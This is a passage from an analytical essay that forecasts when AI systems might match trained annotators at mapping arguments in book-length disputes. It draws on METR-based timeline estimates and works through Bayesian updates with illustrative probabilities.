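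Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's report that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have had. In August, their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They then kept only the simulated futures that matched the new figure, which gave a median arrival date of February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The February result deserves particular caution because it relies on rare cases from a model that had just made a surprising error. They looked for reasons the model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusions.

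Even if they are right about research, machines could still lag at argument maps. METR's estimate is for well-specified tasks, whereas people often disagree about what a good map should contain. Hassabis, who expects AGI within about three years, has named memory as an unsolved problem. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* describes how assistants can lose track of important information over long tasks, which would be a serious weakness in mapping a book.

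A late date for AGI would not rule out the four targets either. A machine could map disputes as well as a trained annotator decades before it could outdo leading lawyers, accountants and engineers at nearly everything. If machines can do almost all intellectual work better than experts, they can almost certainly draw argument maps, so the probability of AGI by 2036 is roughly a lower limit on the probability of meeting the targets by then.

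For example, suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 25% chance by 2036, and gives the structuring target a 95% chance if AGI arrives and 45% if it doesn't. The target's overall chance is then 57.5% (0.25 × 0.95 + 0.75 × 0.45). Raising the chance of AGI by ten points, to 35%, raises the target's overall chance by only five points, to 62.5%.

### What should change the forecast?

Suppose that by the end of 2028 a system matches trained annotators on disputes 20 pages long. A forecaster might have given this an 80% chance under rapid gains, 40% under steady gains and 10% under stagnation. Bayes' rule then gives the new weight of each view:

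new weight = old weight × chance of the observation under that view / total chance of the observation

The total chance is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 43%. Rapid gains contribute 24 of those 43 points, so their new weight is 24/43, or about 56%. The weight on steady gains falls from 40% to 37%, and the weight on stagnation falls from 30% to 7%. The new weights raise the forecast for book-length disputes from 57% to 74%.

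If no system has managed it by then, the forecast should fall to 44%. Someone who would raise their forecast after good news but not lower it when that news doesn't come is breaking the rule. The table applies the same calculation to two other observations, again with illustrative probabilities.

| Observation | Chance under rapid gains, steady gains and stagnation | Forecast if it happens | Forecast if it doesn't |
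|---|---|---|---|
| A system matches annotators on 20-page disputes by the end of 2028 | 80%, 40%, 10% | 74% | 44% |
| AI completes real hour-long tasks at a leading laboratory 80% of the time by the end of 2028 | 90%, 50%, 10% | 74% | 40% |
| The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by less than 15 points in the three years to the end of 2029 | 2%, 10%, 70% | 28% | 67% |

These observations are correlated, so a forecaster shouldn't adjust the forecast by the full amount for each one. Once AI can handle hour-long tasks, success on 20-page disputes is less surprising and should change the forecast less.

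The table also doesn't account for what we would learn about the task itself. Success on 20-page disputes would be evidence both that AI is improving quickly and that machines can learn to draw good maps. That success should therefore raise the chance of reaching the target under every view, and the forecast should probably rise above 74%.

A direct trial would be more informative than any of these general signs. In 2027, researchers could give a leading model a few book-length disputes and compare its number of errors with that of trained annotators. If the model made ten times as many errors as the annotators and its error rate then halved every two years, it would catch up in about six and a half years, well before the deadline. If it made 50 times as many, it would need more than 11 years and miss the deadline unless progress sped up.
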